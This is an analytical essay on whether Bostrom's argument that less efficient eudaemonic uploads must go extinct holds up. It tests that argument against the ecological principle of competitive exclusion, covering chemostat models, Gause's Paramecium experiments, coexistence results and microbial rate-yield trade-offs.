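# Competitive exclusion among agents: must the less efficient type go extinct?

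## The argument that the less efficient type dies out

Competitive exclusion is the ecological principle that two species that depend on the same limited resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely, and the one that does better on that resource ends up with all of it. Ecologists developed the principle for organisms that neither plan nor bargain. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether it also holds for agents, meaning beings that pursue goals, foresee consequences and make agreements. The essay is about whether evolution, if nobody steers it, will go on producing forms of life worth having. Bostrom circulated a draft in May 2001 and published the essay in 2004 in *Death and Anti-Death*, a collection edited by Charles Tandy. The text on his website is a later revision, with references up to 2009.

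The passage appears in a short section titled "Detour". Bostrom has been asking whether agents who care about more than growth could protect themselves just by owning property and trading in a free market. He doubts it partly because property rights may be impossible to enforce perfectly, so agents may steal from one another or fight a general war over resources. If such a war breaks out and nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone, two kinds of organism, one more efficient than the other, are struggling over one resource niche. On ecological grounds, one might expect "that the less efficient kind will eventually die out". He allows in a parenthesis that some of its members may survive if they lose or permanently suppress the inclinations that set them apart. But he finds it far from clear that extinction would follow, because these agents, unlike plants and animals, can form alliances.

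He covers all this in only a few sentences and never lays out the argument he doubts. Its premises are easier to judge once we know which agents he means and why they would be short of anything.

### Uploads and the two scenarios

Bostrom uses "eudaemonic agent" or "hobbyist" for an agent that keeps its consciousness and continues activities that are valuable for their own sake, even though this makes it somewhat less efficient. A fitness-maximizer puts everything into surviving, acquiring resources and multiplying. The two types differ in how they use spare time and energy, but they need not be enemies or differ in intelligence or origin.

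Much of the setting depends on the imagined technology of uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running the mind on a computer. As Bostrom describes the procedure, technicians would freeze the brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software would then reconstruct a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection, and a large enough computer could run a model of the whole. According to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways in which humanity could lose its future, a successful upload would preserve the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. Uploading alone therefore doesn't make a fitness-maximizer, because an upload starts with the values of the person scanned.

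Uploads do multiply much faster than humans, though. A human couple can produce about one child a year, which then takes about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. An upload can copy itself almost at once, and the copy is already adult. Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of such a population at days or less; at one doubling a day, one upload would become more than a billion in thirty days. No economy could keep up with unchecked copying, which is exponential. Even colonists spreading in every direction at the speed of light would gain new resources only at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed. Unless something limits copying, average income falls until nobody can afford to copy often, and this scarcity makes the two types compete.

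According to Bostrom, present conditions hide the problem because the world economy has long grown faster than the world population. Humans reproduce slowly, and most people want fewer children than they could have. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, since human dispositions formed in an older environment and do not maximize fitness (the rate at which a type multiplies) in the present one. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, are an exception, averaging nine children per woman in a 1953 study he cites. Their case also illustrates how selection can act on values. They multiply because of something they believe, and the belief spreads with them to the extent that their children adopt it.

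Bostrom describes two scenarios of where such selection might lead among uploads. In one, which he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to separate individual faculties from uploaded minds and connect them with faculties from others. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more. An upload can buy arithmetic by the hour, hire a language module to phrase its thoughts, and eventually pay an executive module to read its goals and manage its affairs. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, but they lose ground to those who buy the cheaper service. The process could end in a rich and technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom considers that absence of consciousness the catastrophe. He would not object to machines replacing biological humans in itself, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind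 on neurons and a mind on silicon.

He grants that the outsourcing might stop well short of this. A mathematics module might work properly only with a matching language module, and both only with a matching executive module, so that the most efficient bundle is about the size of a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of that. Human-like minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurology, which would no longer apply.

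In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, consciousness survives but the things that make it worth having disappear. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship for their own sake. The dispositions behind these pleasures were adaptive in the past but may not remain so. The fittest workers of the future might do dull, repetitive labour without a break for a tiny gain in output. Bostrom returned to this idea in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014), a passage from his book *Superintelligence*. There he argues that the owners of capital who employ uploads could set their workers' mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery, and would pick whichever mood is most productive. Neither happy nor unhappy workers would then need to die out, because the employer would make the selection in advance.

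### The premises

Written out in full, the argument that the eudaemonic agents die out goes as follows.

1. One type, the fitness-maximizers, is lastingly more efficient than the other.
2. Both types depend on the same limited niche, that is, on the same set of resources and conditions.
3. Nothing but efficiency decides which type gets the resource.
4. Where 1, 2 and 3 hold, the population of the less efficient type falls to zero.
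5. Members of the less efficient type cannot change type.

Therefore the eudaemonic type goes extinct, and its members perish with it.

Bostrom states the efficiency gap and the shared niche roughly as they appear here. This report adds the numbering and the other premises, which are needed to get from those two to extinction.

Bostrom's scenarios assume the efficiency gap, and he does not try to prove it. An agent that spends resources on hobbies has less left for growth than one that doesn't, provided the hobbies bring in nothing. But apparently useless behaviour often has benefits. Only a fit peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, so the tail is a reliable signal of fitness, and dancing, poetry and expensive clothes may work the same way among humans. If that continued, eudaemonic agents might not be less efficient. Bostrom gives three reasons for not counting on it. First, much display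 in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads reproduce without sex. Second, auditors could verify an agent's qualities using fewer resources than any display would take, just as lenders today check bank statements rather than Rolex watches. Third, a display that did persist might have no value in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth. These are fair reasons for doubt, but they don't show that play and consciousness would stop being useful, and the argument requires that they stop permanently.

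The argument also assumes a shared niche, in which both types want space, sunlight and matter. Elsewhere in the essay, though, Bostrom expects many non-eudaemonic agents to be harmless or even useful to eudaemonic ones, as other species are to humans. He sees an evolutionary danger only in those that reduce the total size of the niches open to eudaemonic agents.

The argument seems to depend mostly on premise 3, that nothing but efficiency decides who gets the resource. Producing less than a neighbour does not make an agent poorer than it was before, and it ends with nothing only if somebody takes what it holds. *Existential Risks* says that if some authority enforced property rights almost perfectly, the hobbyists would lose only in relative terms, with a shrinking share of the total. Without such enforcement they might well go extinct, as weaker competitors for the same ecological niche.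 Bostrom gives one sentence of the later essay to why the weaker competitors should also lose a contest of theft. He writes that either side could rob the other, but since the eudaemonic agents are less productive, one would expect a net flow of resources away from them. This assumes that the more productive side is also better at robbery or at defence, which may be true on the whole but does not follow from its being more productive.

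Premise 4, that the less efficient type then falls to zero, applies the ecological principle of competitive exclusion to agents. Bostrom cites no ecologist for it and treats extinction as the typical result when one type of organism outcompetes another. The premise is conditional, so it could be true even in a world where eudaemonic agents flourish, if that world lacks the efficiency gap, the shared niche or the rule of efficiency.

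The argument also depends on the premise that members cannot change type. Without it, the argument shows at most that the eudaemonic type disappears, which can happen even if every individual who belonged to it survives as another type. The premise is safe enough for plants and animals, because an organism cannot change species when its own is losing, but it is doubtful for people. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which takes up Bostrom's theme, uses the spread of agriculture as a historical case of competition producing an outcome that nobody had chosen. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over land. The hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming themselves. Those who took up farming survived, but their former way of life disappeared.

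### Where the exception and the objection fall

Bostrom's parenthesis about lost or suppressed inclinations is an exception to the premise that members cannot change type. Agents who lose their eudaemonic inclinations leave the less efficient type before it dies out, as the hunter-gatherers did when they turned to farming, so they can survive its extinction. Suppression is harder to classify. An agent who still values music and idleness but never acts on these values has kept its eudaemonic values but given up the behaviour, which is what matters in competition. Whether the eudaemonic type survives in such agents depends on whether it is defined by values or by behaviour.

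Less efficient uploads may often change type instead of dying out. Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* that agents who can predict part of their own evolution can modify themselves immediately, without waiting for competitors to push them out. In the later essay, he extends this to whole powers, which may cut back their eudaemonic activities as soon as they foresee that they would otherwise lose. Changing type may therefore save the agents, but it doesn't protect their values and could even make those values disappear sooner.

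His remark about alliances bears on the premise that efficiency alone decides who gets the resource. He thinks mixed and shifting coalitions are more likely than a war between all the eudaemonic agents and all the others, and that each coalition might bargain for the support of agents who had not yet joined one. An agent's final share would then depend partly on which coalition it had joined and on what terms. If agents could also commit themselves to a coalition permanently and verifiably, some eudaemonic agents might end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed. Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from settling the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage of defence over attack. Each would make the same premise false, since, for instance, an inefficient defender could keep its resources if nobody could dislodge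 it.

In the appendix to *Existential Risks*, Bostrom outlines the whole argument in eleven steps. He does not mention alliances there, and extinction is the only danger the hobbyists face once their property is insecure. The appendix is a summary, and *Existential Risks* (2002) already cites *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) as a 2001 working paper, so the omission is not good evidence that he changed his mind between the two publications.

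### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom argues that eudaemonic agents could die out, not that they will. He is opposing what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good because it has so far led to minds, culture and rising prosperity. To rebut this view, he needs only to show that bad outcomes are possible and that nobody has strong grounds for ruling them out. He recommends agnosticism, since he sees no strong reason for or against assuming that the dystopian course is the default. If it is, he argues, only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent it. *Existential Risks* similarly describes its eleven steps as a suggestive narrative rather than a rigorous proof.

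Bostrom keeps to the same position in the 2014 passage. He imagines workers anxiously fixated on avoiding mistakes, then points out that the most productive state of mind might equally be joyful eagerness, in which case an economy of uploads could be close to paradise. He claims that nobody knows which state of mind would be the most productive.

Bostrom also denies that the winners would deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, he remarks, the pathogens would have proved fitter, but nobody would call the result good. Fitness in his sense also depends on the surroundings, including laws and institutions. A society that taxed outsourcing and subsidized eudaemonic minds would change which type was fitter. He rejects calling such a policy help for the weak and unfit, because the way a society is arranged partly defines who counts as strong. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as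 one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and such a future may be good or bad. His own example is farming, which spread across nearly the whole world although the early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the foragers they displaced.

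## What the principle of competitive exclusion says

The idea that a less efficient type must go extinct comes from ecology. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) stated it in four words: "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He admitted that all four words are ambiguous, but kept them because a neater sentence would have hidden how little ecologists knew about the principle's limits. His fuller version applies to two populations that do not interbreed, occupy the same ecological niche, and live in the same territory. If one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, it will eventually displace the slower one completely, and the slower one will go extinct.

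Hardin called this the weak form because it applies only if one population really is faster. In practice, ecologists assume that one population always has some advantage, based on what he called the axiom of inequality, that no two things or processes in the real world are exactly equal.

To explain why a tiny advantage is enough to exclude a competitor, Hardin imagined a savings bank with two depositors. One earns 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever the two accounts together reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to each depositor's balance. The cap represents the limited food and shelter in a natural environment. Eventually the depositor with the higher rate has all the money. Hardin did not calculate how long this would take. If the interest is annual, the ratio between the two accounts doubles about every 7,000 years, which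 is longer than recorded history but short in geological time.

### From Grinnell to Hardin

Darwin came close to the principle in *On the Origin of Species*. He argued that competition is most severe between closely related forms because they fill nearly the same place in the economy of nature, and gave examples such as the small Asiatic cockroach driving out its larger relative in Russia. But Hardin found no unambiguous statement of the principle in Darwin's early essays, and only suggestive passages in the *Origin*. The earliest clear statement he quotes is from 1904, by the American naturalist Joseph Grinnell. Grinnell wrote that every animal tends to increase geometrically until food runs short, and that several species can live in one place only by adapting to different foods or ways of getting food. If two species have roughly the same food habits, he wrote, "One will crowd out the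 other." In the 1920s and 1930s, the mathematicians Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka derived similar results from equations.

The Moscow biologist Georgii Gause studied the question in the laboratory. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), he complained that biologists had discussed the struggle for existence at length since Darwin, but hardly anyone had tried to find out what it really was. His best-known experiments used *Paramecium*, a genus of single-celled animals that feed on bacteria and yeast. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* summarizes the design: Gause grew three species in tubes of medium that contained both foods, first alone and then in pairs. Alone, each species multiplied until it reached a stable population. *P. caudatum* died out when grown with *P. aurelia*, which also fed mainly on floating bacteria, but it survived alongside *P. bursaria*,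 which ate mainly yeast.

In the pairing that ended in extinction, Gause renewed the water daily and supplied food at a constant rate. *P. caudatum* was ahead at first, but *P. aurelia* then recovered and eliminated it, so stopping the experiment early would have suggested the wrong winner.

*P. caudatum* did not always lose. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) examined why in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, and found that *P. caudatum* had the higher rate of increase, whereas *P. aurelia* was better at withstanding the waste products that build up in a crowded tube. Which species has the advantage therefore depends on whether quick use of food or resistance to waste decides the contest. Gause kept the usual loser alive by changing the food and the water. His results support exclusion, but they do not show that either species is the better competitor in general.

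For more than a decade, the ecologist Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers under various conditions. Hardin reports that one species eliminated the other in every experiment, but not always the same one, even when Park kept the environmental settings the same. Hardin attributed the varying outcome to conditions that nobody could control finely enough, though chance in small populations might also explain it. Either way, an experimenter could predict that one species would disappear, but not which one.

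A later experiment with single-celled organisms had a more mixed result. According to R&D World's *Study supports Darwin's hypothesis on competition between species*, a group including the biologist Lin Jiang of Georgia Tech grew species alone and in pairs, and took samples every week for ten weeks. Every species survived alone. In more than half of the pairings, one species drove the other extinct, and this happened more often and faster between close relatives, as Darwin would have expected. The remaining pairs coexisted for the ten weeks, but some may only have needed more time for one species to die out.

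The principle became associated with Gause's name through the British ecologist David Lack, who used it to explain the finches of the Galápagos. In March 1944 about sixty people met at the British Ecological Society to discuss what they called Gause's contention. Lack and Charles Elton defended it. Captain Diver objected that the mathematics and the experiments were both dangerously oversimplified, and gave examples of similar species that apparently lived and fed together. Hardin thought the label was a mistake because Gause had drawn no general conclusion from his experiments and had credited Lotka and Volterra with the theory. He preferred a name that described the idea, and "competitive exclusion" is the name that has lasted.

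### The result for one resource

The clearest mathematical version of the principle concerns microbes in a chemostat, a laboratory vessel for growing them continuously. A pump feeds in fresh medium in which one nutrient is scarce and everything else the microbes need is plentiful. Medium flows out at the same rate, which keeps the volume constant and removes some of the microbes. *Models in Microbial Ecology and Related Problems* (Hsu, 1993) surveys the equations for this vessel and their solutions.

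Write R for the concentration of the scarce nutrient. A type's growth rate per individual rises with R and then levels off:

growth = mR/(K + R)

Here m is the highest rate the type can reach when the nutrient is abundant. K measures how much nutrient the type needs to do well, because at R = K it grows at exactly half its top rate. The outflow removes a constant fraction D of every population per hour. A population of size N therefore changes at the rate N × (mR/(K + R) − D), and holds steady when growth equals loss:

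mR/(K + R) = D

Multiplying out gives mR = DK + DR, and so the nutrient level at which the type just breaks even is

R* = KD/(m − D)

The type can survive in the vessel only if m is greater than D and the incoming medium has a nutrient concentration above R*. Its population grows when the concentration in the vessel is above R* and shrinks when it is below.

Microbes use up the nutrient as they grow. A type alone in the vessel multiplies until it has lowered the nutrient to its own R*, where its population stops growing. If a second type with a lower R* arrives, it has more nutrient than it needs, so it multiplies and lowers the level further. The resident type then has too little to replace its losses, and it keeps shrinking while the newcomer holds the nutrient at the new level. The type with the lowest R* wins whatever the starting numbers, as long as it is present.

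The type that can grow faster does not always win, as an example with invented figures shows. Let the loss rate D be 0.2 per hour. Type A has a top growth rate m of 0.5 per hour and K = 1, which gives R* = 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Type B can grow twice as fast, with m = 1, but it needs more nutrient to reach half its top rate, with K = 6. Its R* is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. The two growth rates compare as follows.

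| Nutrient level R | Growth of A per hour | Growth of B per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

In a fresh, rich medium, B grows faster than A. Suppose B fills the vessel and brings the nutrient down to 1.5, where it just replaces its losses. At that level A grows at 0.3 per hour and loses 0.2, so even a few individuals of A will multiply. Once A has brought the nutrient down to 0.67, B grows at only 0.1 per hour against the same loss of 0.2. B then shrinks at 0.1 per hour, halving about every seven hours. A population of a million would fall to one in less than six days.

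Raising the nutrient concentration in the inflow does not help B. A's final population is proportional to the difference between that concentration and A's own R*, so a richer supply produces more of A and still leaves 0.67 unused. The loss rate, which is set by the speed of the pump, matters much more. At R = 4, A and B both grow at 0.4 per hour. If the loss rate is above 0.4, B has the lower R* and wins. If it is above 0.5, A could not survive even alone.

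The argument so far compares each type with a rival that has already settled, so it doesn't cover what happens before then. Hsu sketches a proof that covers every starting point with both types present. It uses a Liapunov function, a quantity that is calculated from the nutrient level and the two populations and never rises as they change. The proof shows that the system must move towards the state in which A holds steady at its own R* and B is gone. The exception is when the two R* values are exactly equal. Any mixture could then persist in theory, but nothing would restore it after a disturbance, so small shocks could eventually bring one type close to extinction.

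### Testing the prediction with bacteria

S. R. Hansen and S. P. Hubbell published the best-known test of these equations in 1980. They first grew the competitors separately on tryptophan, the nutrient that would be scarce, and measured each one's growth constants. From these they calculated each type's R* and predicted the winner before any competition took place. Hsu describes three experiments.

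In the first experiment, a strain of *Escherichia coli* competed with a strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. In the second, two variants of the same *E. coli* strain competed. One variant was resistant to the antibiotic nalidixic acid but susceptible to another, spectinomycin, and the other variant had the opposite pattern. In both experiments the type with the lower R* won, even though Hansen and Hubbell started it in much smaller numbers.

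For the third experiment they used the two *E. coli* variants again and added just enough nalidixic acid to bring the two R* values very close together. Both variants were still in the vessel when the experiment ended after 120 hours. This fits the theory but is limited evidence for coexistence, because one variant could have been declining too slowly to disappear in that time. If type A from the example had a rival that differed only in having a K one per cent higher, the rival's numbers would halve about every 24 days. Almost nine tenths of them would remain after 120 hours, even though the rival would eventually go extinct.

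In *Interactions of Tetrahymena pyriformis, Escherichia coli, Azotobacter vinelandii, and Glucose*, Jost, Drake and colleagues (1973) also found competitive exclusion in a chemostat. When two bacteria competed for glucose, one displaced the other at every holding time they tried. The holding time is the average time that medium stays in the vessel, so a longer one means a lower loss rate. In the model's terms, the same bacterium had the lower R* throughout the range, unlike A and B, whose order reverses at 0.4. Reeves (2004) describes the general finding that no more than one species survives on a single limiting nutrient in a well-stirred chemostat, and contrasts it with nature, where a large body of water contains many species of phytoplankton.

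### The conditions behind the theorem

The contrast could have many explanations, because a chemostat meets conditions that lakes and societies usually don't. One resource limits both types. Its supply and the loss rate are constant, and stirring gives every individual the same access to it. The types affect each other only by consuming this resource. Their growth constants never change, and the result holds only as time goes to infinity. Mathematicians have relaxed most of these conditions one at a time and found that coexistence often becomes possible.

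Changing conditions alone can allow two types to coexist. Hsu reports numerical studies in which this happens when the concentration of the inflow rises and falls regularly, and similar results when the rate of outflow varies. The example of A and B suggests how this can work. If the loss rate alternated between values below and above 0.4, each type would have periods that suited it. Whether both survived would depend on how long the periods lasted and how much each type lost in between.

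Poor mixing has a similar effect. A gradostat is a row of connected chemostats with plentiful nutrient at one end and little at the other. Two types can coexist in it for some settings, and calculations that Hsu cites suggest that coexistence becomes more likely with more vessels. Agents spread over great distances would also be poorly mixed.

The condition that the types interact only through the resource excludes most of the interactions Bostrom has in mind. Microbes in these models do not rob, defend, trade with or protect one another. Even a modest extra interaction can change the outcome. R. E. Lenski and S. Hattingh modelled two types competing for one nutrient in a medium containing a poison. One type is susceptible to the poison, and the other is resistant and removes it, which incidentally benefits the susceptible type. With suitable constants, the two coexist, and their numbers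 rise and fall in a cycle.

Hardin noticed that human competitors can act to prevent exclusion. He wrote that a businessman who expects to be the last one standing may praise rugged individualism, while one who has doubts will try to restrain competition, for instance by forming a cartel. Hardin quoted an 1883 passage by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand about two merchants who sell identical goods. It would be in their interest to unite or agree on a price, but if each undercuts the other, the price can fall without limit. On this view, the principle describes what happens if nobody intervenes, and businesses and legislators often have reason to intervene. Bostrom makes much the same point about agents at war in his remark about alliances.

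The theorem also requires each population to keep the same m and K forever, so a losing type cannot adapt. Real species sometimes do, and Hardin allowed for this. He expected that when two similar species meet, either one would extinguish the other or they would be, or become, ecologically different. The argument about eudaemonic agents needs the same restriction, so one of its premises is that members cannot change type.

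The pump in a chemostat removes part of every population, however well its members are doing, and R* rises from zero as the loss rate, D, rises from zero. If no individual ever died or washed out, D and every type's R* would be zero. One type could still grow faster than the other and take most of the new resource, but the slower type would not shrink. Extinction in the model therefore requires both a rival that keeps the resource scarce and a steady loss that a type must replace. Agents who neither age nor lose what they hold would still face scarcity, but they would have no losses to replace.

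### When populations cycle

So far, every case in which both types survive has added something to the original setting, such as a seasonal supply or a second vessel. In *Competitive Exclusion*, Armstrong and McGehee (1980) described two predators that coexist even though their surroundings are constant and well mixed and they share a single resource, a living prey species.

Volterra's original proof assumed that a type's growth rises in a straight line with the resource. Most real growth curves flatten, because a predator can only eat so much. In Armstrong and McGehee's example, predator 1's growth curve flattens and predator 2's is a straight line. Predator 1 breaks even at a prey density of 100 and predator 2 at about 110, so by the rule of the lowest R*, predator 1 should win.

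But predator 1 and the prey never settle down when they are alone together. The predators multiply until they have eaten most of the prey, then starve. The prey recover, and the cycle starts again. Because of the flattening curve, predator 1 loses more when prey are scarce than it gains when they are plentiful. With the constants in the example, it shrinks by about 0.057 per unit of time when the prey density is 20, but grows by only about 0.017 when the density is 180. A predator 1 population that spent half its time at each density would decline, even though the average is 100, at which it could hold steady if the density were constant. Over a whole cycle it therefore needs an average prey density above 100.

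Predator 2 does not have this problem because its growth rises in a straight line with prey density. Gains and losses cancel out, so only the average density matters. Predator 1's cycle keeps that average above 110, so a few individuals of predator 2 can enter and multiply. If predator 2 has the prey to itself, the density settles at about 110, and predator 1 can also increase from small numbers because it needs only 100. Armstrong and McGehee ran a computer simulation that began with predator 1 and the prey in their cycle, then added a very small amount of predator 2. Predator 2 spread, and all three species went on cycling together.

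They cautioned that the ability of each type to invade the other does not always guarantee coexistence. In some systems with three competing species, each one repeatedly nears extinction and recovers. But they had already proved separately in 1977 that the two predators can both persist, and another mathematician extended the proof to any number of species sharing one living resource.

Types cannot coexist through such cycles if the single resource is not alive. Armstrong and McGehee proved that all types but one die out when they compete for a nutrient, or for space that becomes free again when its occupant dies. The growth curves can have any shape, provided that more of the resource always means faster growth and one type has the lowest R*. Bostrom expects his agents to want space, sunlight and matter. If only one of these were scarce and the theorem's other conditions held, the less efficient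 type could not rely on such cycles to survive.

Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, built a model in which any number of species can coexist on four non-living resources. Three species compete for three of the resources, and their populations never stop fluctuating. These fluctuations act like changing seasons for the species that share the fourth resource. The model disproves the broad version of the principle, that there can never be more species than resources, though it doesn't show that such communities are common. It remains true that a community in which every population returns to a fixed level after a disturbance cannot contain more species than limiting resources.

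The ecologist L. C. Cole argued in 1960 that every real population is finite, and that chance fluctuations will eventually wipe out any finite population, with or without a competitor. Armstrong and McGehee accepted this, conceding that equations of coexistence like theirs can show a strong tendency to persist but cannot prove that any species will last forever.

### Whether the principle is a tautology

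Many ecologists have suspected that no evidence could count against the principle. If one of two similar species dies out, supporters of the principle take this as confirmation. If both species survive, supporters conclude that the niches must have differed in some unnoticed way. Lack reasoned this way about three species of Galápagos ground finch that lived in the same habitat on the same islands. He concluded that something had to be keeping them from competing effectively. The reasoning was circular, but the search it prompted led him to reconsider the differences between their beaks, which he had previously thought unimportant for their diet.

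Hardin accepted that the reasoning was circular but defended it. He compared the principle to Newton's first law, under which a body keeps moving in a straight line unless a force acts on it. No body in the universe is free of gravity, so nobody has ever observed one moving with no force on it. When a body's path curves, physicists attribute the curve to a force rather than reject the law. He argued that scientists test such laws only as parts of a whole model, and that when a prediction fails they have to decide which part to change.

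The analogy is fair, but physicists can calculate the force of gravity without first looking at the path they want to explain, so observations can show that their model is wrong. Ecologists in 1960 usually had no independent way to tell whether two niches were the same. Hardin admitted that nobody yet knew what the whole ecological system was.

Other ecologists responded differently to the same charge. As Armstrong and McGehee recount, L. B. Slobodkin thought in 1961 that the principle was only a rule of procedure for studying cases of coexistence. G. Evelyn Hutchinson, also in 1961, saw it as a strength that the principle was nearly a tautology, because a biologist can rely on a theory that is true by logic alone and look for whatever has allowed the species to live together. He had in mind the many kinds of plankton that share a few nutrients in apparently uniform water, and suggested that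 conditions might change too often for any one of them to displace the others.

Armstrong and McGehee's results are hard to reconcile with Hutchinson's confidence. They show that two predator species can coexist on one prey species in a constant environment, and a logical truth can't have counterexamples. Logic guarantees only that exclusion follows from certain assumptions about growth, mixing and the resource. Whether a real population satisfies those assumptions is a question of fact.

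The chemostat also provides the independent measurement that was missing in 1960. Hsu contrasts its equations with the older ones of Lotka and Volterra, whose competition coefficients nobody can measure until the competitors interact. With the chemostat equations, an experimenter can measure m and K for each microbe separately, calculate R*, and predict the winner. Hansen and Hubbell did this, and their first two experiments could have disproved their predictions.

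Nobody has such figures for eudaemonic agents or fitness-maximizers. Inferring that a type was less efficient because it disappeared, or that it had its own niche because it survived, repeats the ecologists' circular reasoning. To predict that eudaemonic agents will go extinct, we would first have to establish what they compete for, what they lose over time, and how little they can live on.

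## What it means for one type to be more efficient

The argument's first premise is that fitness-maximizers are persistently more efficient than eudaemonic agents. Efficiency usually means output per unit of resource, so the more efficient of two bakers gets more loaves from a sack of flour. But the other baker may work faster or be better able to stay in business when flour is scarce. Selection acts on fitness, and a type can have any one of these three advantages without being fitter overall.

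The chemostat equations treat these three kinds of efficiency separately. The constant m is a type's maximum growth rate, and R* measures how little nutrient it can live on. Yield, the amount of new cells a type builds from each unit of nutrient, does not appear in the formula for R*. Suppose two types have the same m and K, but one builds twice as many cells from the same nutrient. Alone in the vessel, it would reach twice the population, but neither type could displace the other because their R* values are equal. Growth is the rate of consumption multiplied by the yield, and the lower-yield type matches the other's growth by consuming nutrient at twice the rate.

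The environment matters as well. Type A from the earlier example beat type B at a loss rate D of 0.2 per hour. If the experimenter speeds up the pump until D is 0.45, both types need more nutrient to break even:

A: R* = 1 × 0.45/(0.5 − 0.45) = 9

B: R* = 6 × 0.45/(1 − 0.45) = 4.9

B now brings the nutrient down to 4.9. At that level A grows at about 0.415 per hour and loses 0.45, so its numbers halve roughly every twenty hours. Neither type has changed, but losses are heavier, and A was already too close to its maximum growth rate of 0.5 per hour to grow much faster and offset them.

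Uploads spreading into unclaimed territory, where resources are plentiful, would be like microbes in fresh medium, where B has the advantage. Uploads that have filled their territory and seldom lose a member would be more like microbes in the slow vessel, where A wins. So the type that leads the expansion might not be the one that lasts. In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubted that competitiveness has a single measure. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and three competitors can form a circle in which each beats the next.

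A eudaemonic agent's efficiency depends largely on when it spends resources on activities that don't help it compete. If consciousness uses a fixed amount of resources, an agent that refuses to give it up needs more to sustain itself than one without it. An agent that plays only when it has resources to spare grows more slowly in good times, but it can survive on as little as an agent that never plays.

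### Thrifty types and wasteful ones

Baker's yeast can get energy from sugar by respiration or fermentation. According to *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior*, respiration yields 32 units of ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, for each unit of glucose, while fermentation yields only 2. But fermentation uses up glucose much faster. To take invented speeds, if a respiring cell consumes one unit of glucose in a given time and a fermenting cell consumes twenty, the fermenter makes 40 units of ATP and the respirer makes 32. If growth depends only on ATP, the fermenter multiplies a quarter faster, although a population of only fermenters would get a sixteenth as much energy from the same sugar as a population of only respirers.

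The respirer cannot benefit from using sugar efficiently here, because the fermenter eats whatever sugar the respirer leaves. *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model* treats the conflict between rate and yield as a social dilemma, in which selfishness benefits each individual unless everyone is selfish.

*The complex relationship between microbial growth rate and yield* credits Westerhoff, Pfeiffer and their colleagues with a thermodynamic explanation for why evolution has not produced cells that are both fast and efficient. A chemical reaction runs forward because it releases energy. If a cell captured all of that energy, the products would hold as much energy as the starting materials did, and the reaction would not run forward. The reaction goes faster when the cell gives up some of the energy as heat. Fast growth also requires cells to make protein quickly, which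 takes a lot of resources.

This reasoning applies most directly to a single reaction, whereas a cell runs a network of them, but some experiments on cells support it. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* cites two groups who kept yeast in chemostats for long periods and found that the evolved strains grew faster but had a lower yield. Other experiments have not found this trade-off. The trade-off also holds only at the limit of what a cell can do, since a badly organized cell can be both slow and wasteful. In the model behind *Laboratory evolution reveals a two-dimensional rate-yield tradeoff in microbial metabolism*, two strains can grow equally fast while one consumes more glucose and has a lower yield.

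Efficiency benefits a type when competitors can't take the resources it saves. According to *Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield*, selection favours fast growth in a well-mixed, nutrient-rich environment, but success in an isolated niche with limited resources depends on the total number of offspring. If each yeast cell in the example had its own sealed drop of sugar water, the respirer could leave sixteen times as many descendants as the fermenter. According to *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity*, the trade-off between growth rate and yield is enough to let fast, wasteful yeast and slow, efficient yeast coexist where conditions change with the seasons.

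A sealed drop keeps competitors from taking the yeast's resources, as an enforced property right would for Bostrom's hobbyists. But in the open struggle over resources that Bostrom imagines, the winners could be the type that is less efficient in the ordinary sense of output per unit of resource. Fitness-maximizers might burn half of every star system to reach the next one first. The premise therefore has to be about fitness, and showing that eudaemonic agents produce less per unit of resource is not enough to establish it.

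### Workers, owners and values

Microbes do their own eating and growing, but agents can hire others or build machines, so it is less obvious what has to be efficient. Carlsmith distinguishes the labour, the values that direct it and the things valued. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children, who are what the parents value, don't need to be good at guarding.

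Carlsmith expects that biological humans will eventually be uncompetitive at almost all work once advanced AI exists. He does not think this alone makes human values uncompetitive, because people might own AI systems that earn money and fight on their behalf, then spend the proceeds on whatever they care about. But he finds this picture strange, and doubts that values separate so neatly from the power to pursue them.

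If the machines an agent owns count toward its efficiency, much of the efficiency gap in Bostrom's scenarios disappears. An upload that likes doing its own arithmetic could own a specialist module, sell the output, and still do sums for pleasure. Its remaining disadvantage would be the money it spends on pleasure instead of growth. If its property earns 10 per cent a year and it spends a tenth of the return on music, its wealth grows at 9 per cent, while a fitness-maximizer with identical machines grows at 10. That difference comes entirely from the owners' values.

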